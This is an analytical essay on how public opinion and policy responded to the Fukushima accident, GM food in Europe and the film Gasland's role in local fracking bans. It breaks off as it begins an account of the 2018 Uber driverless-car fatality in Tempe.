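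Outside Germany, support for nuclear energy fell in Japan, Switzerland, Belgium and Italy but did not change drastically in Britain. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* analysed a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. Support fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those building new reactors. Whether a country already produced nuclear power made no difference, and neither did press freedom. The survey took place after the accident, so it relied on people's memory of their earlier views, which those who had changed their minds may have misremembered.

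The result for press freedom is only weak evidence against accounts, such as Mazur's, in which journalists drive the reaction. One would expect a free press to publish more alarming coverage, but governments that restrict the press may still allow plenty of news about an accident in another country.

### An accident is also evidence about risk

People who turned against nuclear power in March 2011 may have been reacting to frightening pictures. They may also have had good reason, because a rich country with decades of experience had lost control of three reactors. Viewers of *The Day After* learned little about nuclear war that experts hadn't already said, but news of a reactor accident contains new information about how reactors fail. An ordinary poll cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of the attention.

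Comparisons between countries help a little, since people were reacting to the same accident. After Three Mile Island, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but changed very little in Japan and West Germany, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. In France it fell slightly, if it changed at all, although 76% of the French considered the accident serious and only 13% thought their country was immune from one like it. If people had only been updating their estimates of how often reactors fail, their reactions should have been more alike. But reactors and regulators differ between countries, and a French voter could reasonably believe that France's were better.

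American answers about safety support the same conclusion. Support for new plants fell steeply in the spring of 1979, but the share of people who called plants at least somewhat safe did not. Perhaps the accident made people think about a risk they had already accepted. Or the answer options may have been too coarse to show a loss of confidence, since the share choosing "very safe" fell five points, to 21%.

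### Support recovers

Gallup first found a majority of Americans opposed to nuclear energy in 2016, five years after the Fukushima accident (Common Dreams, 2016). It has asked since 1994 whether people favour using nuclear energy to generate electricity. Support was at a record 62% in 2010, and a majority was still in favour in 2012, when Gallup first asked after the accident. Support had fallen to 51% by 2015 and to 44% in 2016, when 54% were opposed.

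Fukushima probably did not cause the seven-point fall in support between 2015 and 2016. Support among Republicans dropped from 68% to 53% in that year. Oil and gas were unusually cheap in early 2016, which is consistent with Bisconti's argument that people back nuclear power when they worry about energy. In its latest American survey, Bisconti Research (2026) also found that people who saw energy as a more serious problem were more favourable to nuclear energy.

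Support then recovered. Americans were split 49% to 49% in 2019, according to Gallup (2019). By March 2025, 61% were in favour and 35% opposed, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. In March 2026 Gallup asked a different question, whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, and 46% said yes, up from 32% in 2019. That was the highest figure since Gallup began asking the question in 2013, according to its *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Opposition to a plant in one's own area has fallen more slowly, from 63% in 2001 to 53% in 2026.

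These swings are easier to understand if most people rarely think about nuclear power. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, concluded that most Americans consider it only when a pollster asks. Their answers often reflect political and cultural identity rather than a settled view of the technology. When views are this loosely held, small differences in a survey can affect the results. *Comparing the opinion polls*, from the antinuclear group NIRS, notes that Gallup and the industry's pollster ask almost the same question and tend to get very different results.

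German opinion has also moved towards nuclear power. In 2011 the public largely supported the change of energy policy, according to Goebel and colleagues' earlier paper. *German poll* (Shelton, 2025) reported that in a March 2025 Innofact poll, 55% wanted to return to nuclear power and 36% did not. A year later, 53% of Germans said that leaving nuclear power had been wrong and 40% said it had been right (SINUS-Institut, *40 Jahre Tschernobyl*, 2026). These polls asked different questions, so they cannot show exactly how far opinion has moved since 2011.

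People can also regret closing old plants without being enthusiastic about new ones. When the same survey asked which sources should supply Germany's electricity in future, 39% chose nuclear power, compared with 62% for solar and 60% for wind.

The age pattern in the SINUS survey is surprising if memories of accidents sustain opposition to nuclear power. Among Germans aged 70 and over, who were adults when Chernobyl exploded, 60% called the phase-out wrong, compared with 38% of those under 30. Of the respondents who had heard of Chernobyl, 53% said it had not changed their basic attitude to nuclear power. That share was 86% among voters for the far-right AfD and 24% among Green voters. People are poor judges of what shaped their views 40 years ago, but the gap between parties is large enough to take seriously.

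### Why Germany closed its reactors

Soon after the Fukushima accident, the German government shut down seven of the country's 17 reactors. In June 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

Few governments went as far. Switzerland, where support had also fallen, decided to build no new reactors but let the existing ones run to the end of their working lives. Voters approved the phase-out in 2017. China, India, Russia and South Korea were building reactors in 2011 and continued. Support fell more, on average, in countries with reactors under construction than in others, so a large drop in support did not by itself lead to a phase-out.

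Germany already had a proposal for phasing out nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had enacted a phase-out in 2001, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats had abandoned it only in October 2010, five months before the accident. Ministers therefore did not have to design a new policy or persuade the opposition, which had written most of the existing one. This fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows.

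Germany also had an organised movement that had campaigned against reactors since the 1970s. On the fifteenth anniversary of the Fukushima accident, the newspaper taz argued that the accident led to Germany's nuclear phase-out partly because of this movement's earlier campaigning. The movement also gave politicians reason to expect that voters would still care about nuclear power at the next election.

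The state of Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for almost six decades, voted on 27 March 2011, 16 days after the tsunami. The governing parties were the ones most associated with nuclear power and had the most to lose from a shift in opinion. They lost the state, and the Greens led its next government.

The effects of these factors are hard to separate because Germany had all of them at once. The earlier law probably explains the speed of the phase-out better than the election does. A government worried about one state vote could have stopped at a temporary shutdown, but three months later parliament passed a law restoring a policy that half the political system had never given up. Public opinion after Fukushima may have mattered mainly by ending the last parties' resistance to a phase-out.

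### When opinion turns after the law has passed

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a clear example of lock-in. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it a "major strategic mistake" (Zimová, *German chancellor*, 2026). Two months later he said that Germany could not reverse it (DW, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*, 2026). A small majority of the public agrees that it was a mistake, but the policy has not changed.

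Part of the reason is that, according to DW, a vote to reverse the phase-out would need the support of the AfD, which Merz has said he will not work with. The Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partners, hold the environment ministry, and 62% of their voters still think the phase-out was right.

The larger obstacle is the plants themselves, which crews have been dismantling. The Deep Dive's *Most Germans Support Nuclear Energy Return, Poll Shows* (2025) described a restart as very unlikely because the operators do not want one. The AfD disputed this in May, telling a Bundestag committee that operators and industry associations considered a restart possible, although it acknowledged that views in the industry differed (Bundestag, 2026). New reactors would take many years and a lot of money to build. Repealing the law would therefore not restore the working reactors Germany had in 2010.

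Swiss voters banned the construction of new reactors without ordering any existing plant to close. The operator of one of the country's five reactors shut it down in 2019, but the other four remain in service. According to SRF's *Atomkraft*, 79% of voters in a spring 2026 poll wanted the existing plants to continue as long as they are safe, while 50% favoured a proposal to allow new plants again and 44% opposed it. The association of Swiss electricity companies commissioned the poll, and with 1,015 respondents a six-point lead is barely outside the margin of error. If the lead is real, Swiss voters can act on it while most of the old reactors are still in service.

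A ban on construction, like the European Union's rules on modified crops, lasts until a majority votes to repeal it, which can happen with little public attention. Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016, the same year Gallup first found a national majority against nuclear energy. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) describes a coordinated effort by supporters to shape how people saw the repeal, an effort the news media largely missed. Legislators can loosen or tighten rules against majority opinion when few people are thinking about the issue.

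Whether lock-in is a fault depends on whether the original decision was right. In the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), Schneider maintains that the phase-out made the country much safer and calls new reactors a "nuclear mirage". For someone who agrees, the law kept protecting people after an energy crisis had made them less cautious, as a safety law should. For someone who shares Merz's view, a few months of alarm committed Germany to a mistake that later voters could recognise but not undo. Polls cannot show which view is right, because support for nuclear power in 2026 is no better a measure of its dangers than opposition was in 2011.

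## Genetically modified food in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered or moved from another species, for example to make a plant resist insects. In the late 1990s many Europeans turned against food made from them, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crop or food for more than five years. Accounts of this backlash often start with a British television interview in August 1998. As far as anyone knew, nobody had died or fallen ill from GM food, so the warning that spread was about a possible danger.

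### Before the interview

For years, British ministers told people that beef was safe to eat despite BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 they admitted that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in humans. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares et al., 2010) traced Europe's crisis of confidence in technology and regulation in the 1990s to BSE, contaminated blood and other perceived failures.

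In the autumn of 1996, American exporters began shipping unlabelled GM soya to Europe, mixed with ordinary soya. Officials said it was safe, as they had said of beef, and shoppers had no practical way to avoid it. People did not necessarily object to GM food they could identify. Two British supermarket chains had been selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes since early that year, and it sold well.

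Opposition was already organised in some countries. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in early 1997, soon after the EU approved it, and more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. In May the EU required labels on many foods containing GM soya or maize.

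### Pusztai's rats and the monarch butterfly

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, had fed rats potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that helps protect plants from insects. On 10 August 1998 he appeared on the ITV programme *World in Action* and said that rats fed GM potatoes had stunted growth and damaged immune systems. The interview lasted 150 seconds, according to Rowell's *Don't Worry It Is Safe To Eat*, a book sympathetic to Pusztai. The institute suspended him within days. BioCentury's *Boiled potato* (1998) reported a week later that the furore was based on the wrong results, which came from potatoes with a jack bean gene instead.

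The story returned in February 1999, when scientists from several countries publicly backed Pusztai. His suspension now made him look like a whistleblower. The *Daily Mail*, the *Express* and the *Independent on Sunday* campaigned against "Frankenstein food", and the *Mirror* called Prime Minister Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate it. Blair's government was poorly placed to reassure the public because, as the account published by IATP points out, it hoped that biotechnology would drive the economy.

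In May 1999, the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes*, which drew on six independent reviewers, found that no conclusions should be drawn from the work. The GM potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones, so the rats eating them in the long-term study also received a protein supplement. An inadequate diet could have caused any differences. The researchers apparently knew what each rat had eaten when they measured it. They had also tested several diets on small groups of rats, which makes chance differences likely, and used the wrong statistical tests. Even a sound study of one potato with one inserted gene could not have shown that GM food in general was harmful.

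The reviewers had only the data they could obtain; Pusztai told the society that more existed but did not provide it. He objected that his reports were internal documents unsuited to peer review. The society said that the lack of evidence of harm did not rule harm out, and asked for future safety studies to be peer-reviewed and published. *The Lancet* later published a paper by Pusztai and his colleague Stanley Ewen on changes in the rats' guts. The Royal Society's president said the society would not have published it, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*.

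The Royal Society's verdict became public on 18 May 1999. Two days later *Nature* published a short paper by the entomologist John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University. They had dusted milkweed leaves, the only food of monarch butterfly caterpillars, with pollen from maize modified to produce an insecticide. After four days 44% of the caterpillars on these leaves had died, while all those on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen survived.

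This was a better experiment than Pusztai's, but it did not measure how much pollen caterpillars encounter in the wild. Teams in the United States and Canada then measured this in and around maize fields and concluded in 2001 that the risk to monarch populations was negligible. By then the EU had passed the first of its new laws.

### When opposition began

The Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, asked people in five surveys whether GM food should be encouraged. The first was in 1996, before the interview, and the second in 1999, after the press campaign and the monarch paper. The figures are percentages of those who gave an opinion.

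| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Sweden | 35 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 28 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
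| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| EU average | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 26 |

*The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports the EU averages. They cover 15 countries up to 2002, 25 in 2005 and 27 in 2010, but support also fell in most of the original 15. Each country's sample was about 1,000 people, and in 2005 only half were asked about GM food, so national changes of a few points may be noise.

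In Austria, Denmark and Sweden, about two thirds or more of those with an opinion were against GM food in 1996, and the events of 1998 and 1999 hardly changed that. Support in Britain fell by 15 points between 1996 and 1999, which fits the timing of the press campaign. But support fell just as much in France and by 28 points in Greece, and people in those countries did not read British tabloids. British support had recovered more than half of the loss by 2002. After another fall and recovery, it stood at 44% in 2010, the highest in the EU. If the press campaign turned the British against GM food, much of the shift was temporary.

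Answers to an older survey question suggest that unease was growing well before 1998. Since 1991 the Eurobarometer had asked whether biotechnology would improve life over the next 20 years. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) calculates a score for each country by subtracting the share of pessimists from the share of optimists among people with an opinion. Britain's score fell from 53 in 1991 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, so more than half of the decline came before Pusztai's interview. Germany's score had dropped from 42 to 17 by 1993, before the BSE announcement. In Italy, by contrast, most of the fall came after 1996.

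Optimism about biotechnology then recovered, returning to its 1991 level across the EU by 2005, but support for GM food did not. Europeans had distinguished GM food from other biotechnology even at the height of the controversy. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* found that people in the 1999 survey opposed GM food but were very positive about genetic tests and medicines made with biotechnology.

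Average support fell by 11 points between 1996 and 1999 and by 16 points between 2002 and 2010, although no single story in the later period matched the ones of 1999. The decline lasted, but much of it happened long after the viral moments.

### Did Europeans stop worrying?

A separate series on food safety seems to show the opposite trend. The share of Europeans worried about GM ingredients was 63% in 2005 and 66% in 2010, but 27% in 2019. Ichim treats the fall as real and as an argument for looser rules. *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*, from the campaign group GMWatch, also accepts that concern fell, but argues that people relaxed because manufacturers had taken GM ingredients out of their food.

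Most of the fall may come from a change in the question. In 2005 and 2010, interviewers asked people how worried they were about each risk on a list. In 2019, people chose up to five topics that concerned them most from those they had heard of. Someone fairly worried about GM ingredients but more worried about pesticides, antibiotics and several other things would count as worried in 2010 but might not in 2019. The newer question is closer to a measure of salience than of worry. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022) compared its answers on concern with those from 2019, not 2010.

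The figure has barely changed with the newer kind of question. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025), 25% chose GM ingredients as a concern, as did 43% in Bulgaria, where it was the most common choice. Only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when asked to describe their food worries in their own words. These surveys did not measure support for GM food, so they can't show whether it has risen since 2010.

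### From supermarkets to EU law

Companies acted faster than governments. In spring 1999, the main British supermarkets followed Iceland in removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and large manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé did the same in Britain. Pusztai may well have hastened these withdrawals, and GMWatch credits him with them, but Iceland had acted five months before his interview.

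In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new GM approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to prevent the qualified majority needed for an approval, and the European Commission chose not to override them. No law imposed this moratorium, so it is called "de facto". It extended a gap in approvals that had begun in October 1998 and lasted until May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

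An EU directive of 1990 already required approval before anyone released a GM organism, so the new laws tightened an existing system. The 2001 directive required a fuller assessment of environmental risks, monitoring after approval, and renewal of each approval after at most ten years. Two regulations in 2003 made the new European Food Safety Authority, which the EU had created after BSE, responsible for the scientific assessment of GM food, and required companies to trace GM ingredients. They also extended labelling to products such as refined oil, in which no altered DNA remains. Meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed still need no label.

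Approvals resumed, but farmers still grew few GM crops. In 2015 the EU let member states ban GM crops without showing that the crops were dangerous, and most states banned them. By 2018, according to Ichim, farmers grew GM crops in only two EU countries, on 120,990 hectares, or 0.06% of the world's GM crop area. Spain had 95% of those hectares. Farmers could grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Romanian, Czech and Slovak farmers could legally grow it but had stopped. Research shrank too. Applicants notified authorities of 1,687 field trials between 1991 and 2001, but only 868 between 2002 and 2018.

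New genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, did not exist when legislators wrote the GM rules. They can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM laws. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, and the EU adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional, unless breeders have made them tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide. Other edited plants will stay under the GM rules. The European Commission notes that all edited plants remain under the old system until the regulation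 applies on 17 July 2028.

Critics objected that the Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders", in the words of EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Few others seem to have paid attention. In the 2025 survey, 37% had heard of new food biotechnologies such as genome editing, and 9% chose them as a leading concern. GMWatch predicts that worry will grow once shoppers learn that edited ingredients carry no label, which was also the grievance over soya in 1996.

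### Panic or distrust?

Critics of the European rules say that a weak study and intense press coverage produced decades of costly regulation. People now make the same charge of technology panic about AI. The critics of the European rules have a good case on the science. Pusztai's data could not support his claims, and *The state of the 'GMO' debate*, a study of media coverage, describes a consensus among major scientific bodies that food from GM crops is as safe as any other.

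Their account of the cause is weaker. The EU's approval system for GM crops, the Austrian ban, the first compulsory labels and Iceland's withdrawal all came before the interview, and most Austrians already opposed GM crops by then. The media storm probably explains why British supermarkets moved together within a few months, and it may have encouraged the five governments in June 1999.

Defenders of the rules reply that the media storm exposed justified distrust of regulators and a real lack of labelling and oversight. The timing fits this explanation better. Shoppers in 1997 had good reason to doubt official assurances, and they did not need proof of harm to want a label. But if distrust and missing labels were the whole problem, better rules should have increased support. Gaskell and colleagues found that trust in scientists and industry improved substantially between 1999 and 2005, yet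 support for GM food fell. They concluded that the new laws had done little to calm people's anxieties.

Gaskell and colleagues suggest that shoppers saw no benefit to themselves in GM food, an explanation that fits the later years better. Europeans also thought gene therapy was risky, but supported it because it might cure diseases. The main GM crops of the 1990s helped farmers control weeds and insects, so shoppers gave up nothing by refusing them, even if they thought the risk was small. How natural a product seemed also mattered. In 2010, 55% supported apples modified only with genes from apples or close relatives, while 33% supported other GM apples. The 2026 regulation makes a similar distinction.

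Part of the legacy is lock-in, because the 2001 directive still governs most GM crops. Unlike in Germany's nuclear phase-out, the public had not changed its mind by 2010, so at least until then the rules matched what most people said they wanted.

### The United States and Canada

Americans heard similar stories. The monarch study came from an American university and concerned a butterfly that Americans love. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products and the maker withdrew StarLink, but the government kept approving other GM crops and did not require labels on GM food nationally until 2022.

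Prior trust may account for some of this difference. The United States had no BSE case until 2003, and Gaskell and colleagues found that Americans saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did. But farming and politics differed too. About half the soya that American farmers planted in 1999 was already GM, so a ban would have hurt a large and well-organised group. Hardly anyone in Europe grew GM crops, and Green parties sat in the French, German and Italian governments. Americans did not fully accept GM food either. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, only 37% of adults considered it safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists.

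Canada is a better test, because Gaskell and colleagues found that Canadians viewed GM food much as Europeans did. Canada also had a contaminated-blood scandal in the 1980s and 1990s. Yet it never stopped approving GM crops, and by 2018 it was among the world's five largest growers of them. Its federal agencies decided on approvals, and no group of provinces could block them as five governments did in the EU.

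## Gasland and local bans on fracking

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas from rock that does not release them easily. A company drills a well and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, which cracks the rock and lets the oil and gas escape. Drillers have used the method since the 1940s, but in the early 2000s they combined it with wells that turn sideways to follow thin layers of shale, which takes much more water and can cause more pollution. Production then grew rapidly in the Marcellus Shale, a formation under parts of Pennsylvania, New York, Ohio and West Virginia.

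The documentary *Gasland* (2010) introduced many people to fracking. Its director, Josh Fox, visited households near gas wells and filmed residents setting fire to their tap water. Fox urged viewers to organise locally, whereas *The Day After* had left its viewers to work out a policy for themselves. At the local level, a town board of a few people could vote to keep drillers out.

### From HBO to the public library

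The subscription channel HBO showed *Gasland* in June 2010. The film's producers claimed that 3 million people watched the premiere. *"No Fracking Way!" Documentary Film, Discursive Opportunity, and Local Opposition* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the main study of the film's effects, estimated 1.4 million, assuming that 5% of HBO's subscribers watched. Even the producers' figure is about 3% of the audience for *The Day After*.

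The film then spread more slowly. From August 2010, Fox's team, residents and non-profit groups showed it in libraries, schools and small cinemas. The producers counted more than 150,000 viewers in 250 cities. The film's website helped people contact officials and find local events, and by November 2013 it had recorded more than 183,900 such actions.

*Fighting Science with Science*, a study of campaigns against shale gas in France and Poland, found that French groups showed scenes from *Gasland* at virtually all their first meetings. The film's director, Josh Fox, let them edit it as they liked, and a group in the Ardèche toured local towns with 10- and 20-minute versions. In New Zealand, nearly all of the 25 people interviewed for *Lightning Rods, Earthquakes, and Regional Identities* said the film had influenced the national debate, and they often mentioned the burning tap. These accounts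 show that people noticed the film, but they don't show what would have happened without it, and the Ardèche, for instance, was already highly politicised.

### From talk to protests to bans

Vasi and colleagues tried to measure Gasland's effects at two levels. Nationally, they tracked Google and YouTube searches, tweets and newspaper articles about fracking from 2010 to May 2013. They expected attention to rise when HBO showed the film and again around its Oscar nomination in early 2011.

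Google searches for "Gasland" exceeded searches for "fracking" in June and July 2010, and more than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking that June also mentioned the film. Tweets about fracking increased by about 6% after the broadcast and 9% after the nomination, compared with the month before. The content of the discussion changed less consistently. The word "water" became more common in tweets about fracking after the broadcast but less common in newspaper articles. Tweets mentioned bans no more often after the broadcast, but twice as often after the nomination.

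These national trends are weak evidence that the film had an effect, because there was no comparable country without the film and the industry was expanding anyway. The researchers also searched for the slang word "fracking" rather than "hydraulic fracturing", so some of the apparent growth in interest may come from people adopting a new word for something they were already discussing.

The local evidence is stronger. Vasi and colleagues followed all 3,322 municipalities in their data for the four Marcellus states from 29 July 2010 to 31 May 2013. Fox supplied the dates and places of screenings. They took their data on protests, which they call "mobilisations", from the calendar of an activist website, MarcellusProtest.org, and included any gathering to organise opposition, from a street march to a library debate. The dates of local bans and moratoria came mostly from the campaign group Food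 & Water Watch.

The researchers then used hazard models, which estimate how much each factor multiplies the chance of an event on a given day. The models controlled for population, income, unemployment, votes for Barack Obama in 2008, jobs in oil and gas, the number of non-profit groups, and the distance to wells and to known cases of water contamination.

The coefficients imply that a screening within five miles raised the daily chance of a protest by about 45% over the next two months. Over four months, the average increase was about 19%. On the day of the screening, the chance was 14 times as high, but that figure probably overstates the film's influence because a screening followed by a discussion of how to stop drilling could itself count as a protest.

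Doubling the number of protests was in turn associated with a roughly 70% higher daily chance of a ban. Doubling the number of screenings was associated with an increase of about 55%, or 43% once the model also included protests, though the 43% estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Vasi and colleagues concluded that screenings contributed to bans indirectly, by producing protests. But about four fifths of the link between screenings and bans remained after they accounted for protests. The film may have persuaded some councillors directly, or towns already heading for a ban may have held more screenings.

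### Screenings happen where activists are

Commercial cinemas had shown *An Inconvenient Truth*, but activists probably helped to arrange many screenings of *Gasland*, as Vasi and colleagues acknowledge, and council members in New York and Pittsburgh organised others. So a town with energetic opponents of fracking would have had more screenings, more protests and a better chance of a ban even if the film had no effect on anyone.

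To address this, the researchers matched municipalities that had screenings with similar ones that had none, and again found more protests in the two months after a screening. But matching works only for traits that researchers can measure. It cannot account for a new campaign group or a gas company that starts asking residents to lease their land, either of which could prompt both a screening and a protest.

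The difference in protests shrank within four months, so it was probably not caused by some towns always protesting more than others. But a burst of organising that produced a screening first and protests soon afterwards would look the same as an effect of the film. The data also do not show how often these towns protested before *Gasland*, because the protest calendar begins a month after the HBO broadcast.

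Other research suggests that local conditions mattered a great deal. *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) found that bans in New York State rarely passed in the areas most attractive to drillers, where many landowners hoped to profit. Bans passed mainly on the edge of those areas, where people could see a risk but had little to gain. As fracking became a national controversy, Democratic-leaning towns increasingly adopted bans too, including some with no shale gas beneath them.

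*No Fracking Way* (Cecot, 2018) also examined New York towns. Bans were more likely where more people relied on private water wells and where livestock used more water, and less likely where residents had experience with oil and gas drilling. The best predictor of temporary moratoria was instead the county's recycling rate, which suggests that some moratoria were symbolic.

These findings suggest that *Gasland* would have achieved little in towns where drilling promised large payments. They do not rule out an effect, since the film was about contaminated water and might well have had most influence on people who drink from their own wells. Vasi and colleagues also found that a town was more likely to pass a ban if it had more non-profit groups of any kind, or if nearby towns had already passed one.

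### What national polls missed

In March 2012, nearly two years after the HBO broadcast, 37% of Americans had heard nothing about fracking and another 37% had heard only a little, according to Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Oil and Gas Production Grows* (2012). Among those who had heard of it, 52% favoured it and 35% opposed it. In autumn 2015, the National Survey on Energy and the Environment still found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about fracking.

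Opinion did later turn against fracking. Pew Research Center (2014) found that support for expanding its use fell from 48% in March 2013 to 41% in November 2014, when 47% were opposed. Fox's sequel came out between the two polls, but so did much other news, and the original film was by then more than three years old. Gallup found that opposition rose from 40% to 51% between 2015 and 2016, while the share with no opinion fell from 19% to 13%. Support fell by 11 points among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. An environmental documentary would more plausibly have moved Democrats, so the explanations Gallup suggested, cheap oil and reports of earthquakes, fit better.

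Republicans and Democrats were already far apart on fracking in 2012, when many people knew nothing about it. Among those who had heard of it, 73% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats favoured it. *How Americans feel about hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports that 68% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats wanted more fracking in May 2024. Americans overall opposed expanding it by 53% to 44%, but support had risen seven points since 2020, mostly because of Republicans.

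None of these polls could have detected the effect that Vasi and colleagues describe. If 150,000 people attended screenings, a national sample of 1,500 adults would include about one attendee. But the typical municipality in the study had about 1,900 residents, so 100 people at a screening could be about 5% of the town. The film gave opponents a reason to meet, and an organised group could then take its demand to the town board. A town could ban fracking without any change in its residents' average opinion if those who already disliked drilling began to act together.

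Dryden, a farming town in upstate New York, is an example of this kind of local pressure. For several years, agents for oil and gas companies had been asking residents to lease their drilling rights. Worried residents formed a group and in 2010 began a petition, which eventually had "enough signatures to win an election". After public hearings, the town's bipartisan board voted unanimously in August 2011 to prohibit drilling. Cecot's account of Dryden does not mention *Gasland*, so the case illustrates the effect of residents' organising rather than of the film. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), a study of local resistance to data centres, cites Dokshin's research on these bans.

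Vasi and colleagues measured searches, messages, articles, protests and bans, but did not ask people whether they supported fracking. News reports of the study did not clearly separate action from opinion. Hart Energy, a trade publication, reported that *Gasland* may have been the main trigger for a surge in public opposition.

New York polls come closer to the places where people were organising. According to Common Dreams (2013), the state's voters had once been evenly split on fracking, but a Siena College poll in April 2013 found 45% opposed and 40% in favour. Opposition was higher upstate, at 50%, although the region is more conservative and had more to gain from drilling. Local campaigning may explain this, but people upstate also had more reason to worry about their water.

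### Burning water and the counter-films

The dispute over the film's accuracy centred on its most famous scene. Methane can enter water naturally, and people in some places had set fire to water long before fracking. The film-maker Phelim McAleer challenged Fox about this at a public event and later made *FrackNation* (2013), which attacked Fox's evidence. The gas industry helped promote both it and another rebuttal, *Truthland*. In *FrackNation Sheds Truth on Fracking Debate* (Loris, 2013), a commentator at the conservative Heritage Foundation praised McAleer for showing family farms that had survived thanks to income from gas.

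Critics were right that a burning tap does not show where the gas came from. Even French activists who used the film admitted that it contained inaccuracies. But fracking could be unsafe even if the scene was misleading. Vasi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no research had conclusively proved fracking dangerous. Cecot reports that industry experts and regulators worried most about spills of fracking fluid and wastewater, which could pollute water without making it flammable.

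Whether the counter-films changed anything is unknown. Vasi and colleagues did not measure the films' effects and recommended that other researchers study the industry's campaigns. *FrackNation* also appeared only months before their data end, after many towns had acted.

### New York kept its bans and Texas did not

By 2014 more than 50 New York towns had banned fracking and more than 120 had passed moratoria. It was unclear whether these measures were legal, because state law might have reserved drilling decisions for the state. A gas company sued the town of Dryden within six weeks of its ban. In 2014 New York's highest court ruled that towns could use zoning to keep drillers out.

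Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban on high-volume fracking in New York in December 2014, citing health risks, and officials completed it in 2015. The state had adopted a moratorium in 2008, before *Gasland* was released, so the film cannot have started this process. The film and the local campaigns may have made the moratorium harder to lift, but no study has isolated their influence on Cuomo.

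Legislators wrote the ban into law in the 2020–21 budget and in 2024 extended it to drilling that uses carbon dioxide instead of water (Clukey, *Fracking backers eye reversing New York's 12-year-old ban*, 2026). In April 2026, a family that owns the rights to gas under 164 acres sued the state, arguing that the ban takes their property without compensation. The Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, promised to allow fracking but lost to the incumbent, Kathy Hochul, in November (Associated Press, *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York*, 2026), though voters had many other reasons to choose between them. Because politicians have renewed and extended the ban, it is not a clear case of lock-in.

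Denton, Texas, followed a similar path at first. A councilman announced a screening of *Gasland* in August 2011, residents organised, and in November 2014 voters approved a ban. A local film-maker who had recorded the campaign thought the vote would be the perfect ending for his documentary, according to CounterPunch (2015). But in May 2015 Texas passed a law stopping cities from banning fracking, and Denton repealed its ban the next month.

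When a state law overrides a local one, lawyers call it pre-emption. Yue and Wen argue that pre-emption of local fracking restrictions follows from a widening political gap between cities and the rest of their states. Liberal city governments restrict the industry, and companies appeal to more conservative state politicians. The industry faced more local restrictions in more polarised states. A campaign that wins town by town can therefore succeed without changing national opinion, but a state legislature controlled by its opponents can overturn all its local wins.

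## Filmed crashes of driverless cars

Driverless cars record their own crashes with the cameras and other sensors they need to steer. The company running the car therefore usually has the footage first, and the public sees it only if the company, the police or a regulator releases it. In the dispute over fracking, by contrast, film-makers and residents shot most of the footage.

### The Tempe video

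On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The ride-hailing company Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It was the first known case of a driverless vehicle killing a pedestrian on a public road.

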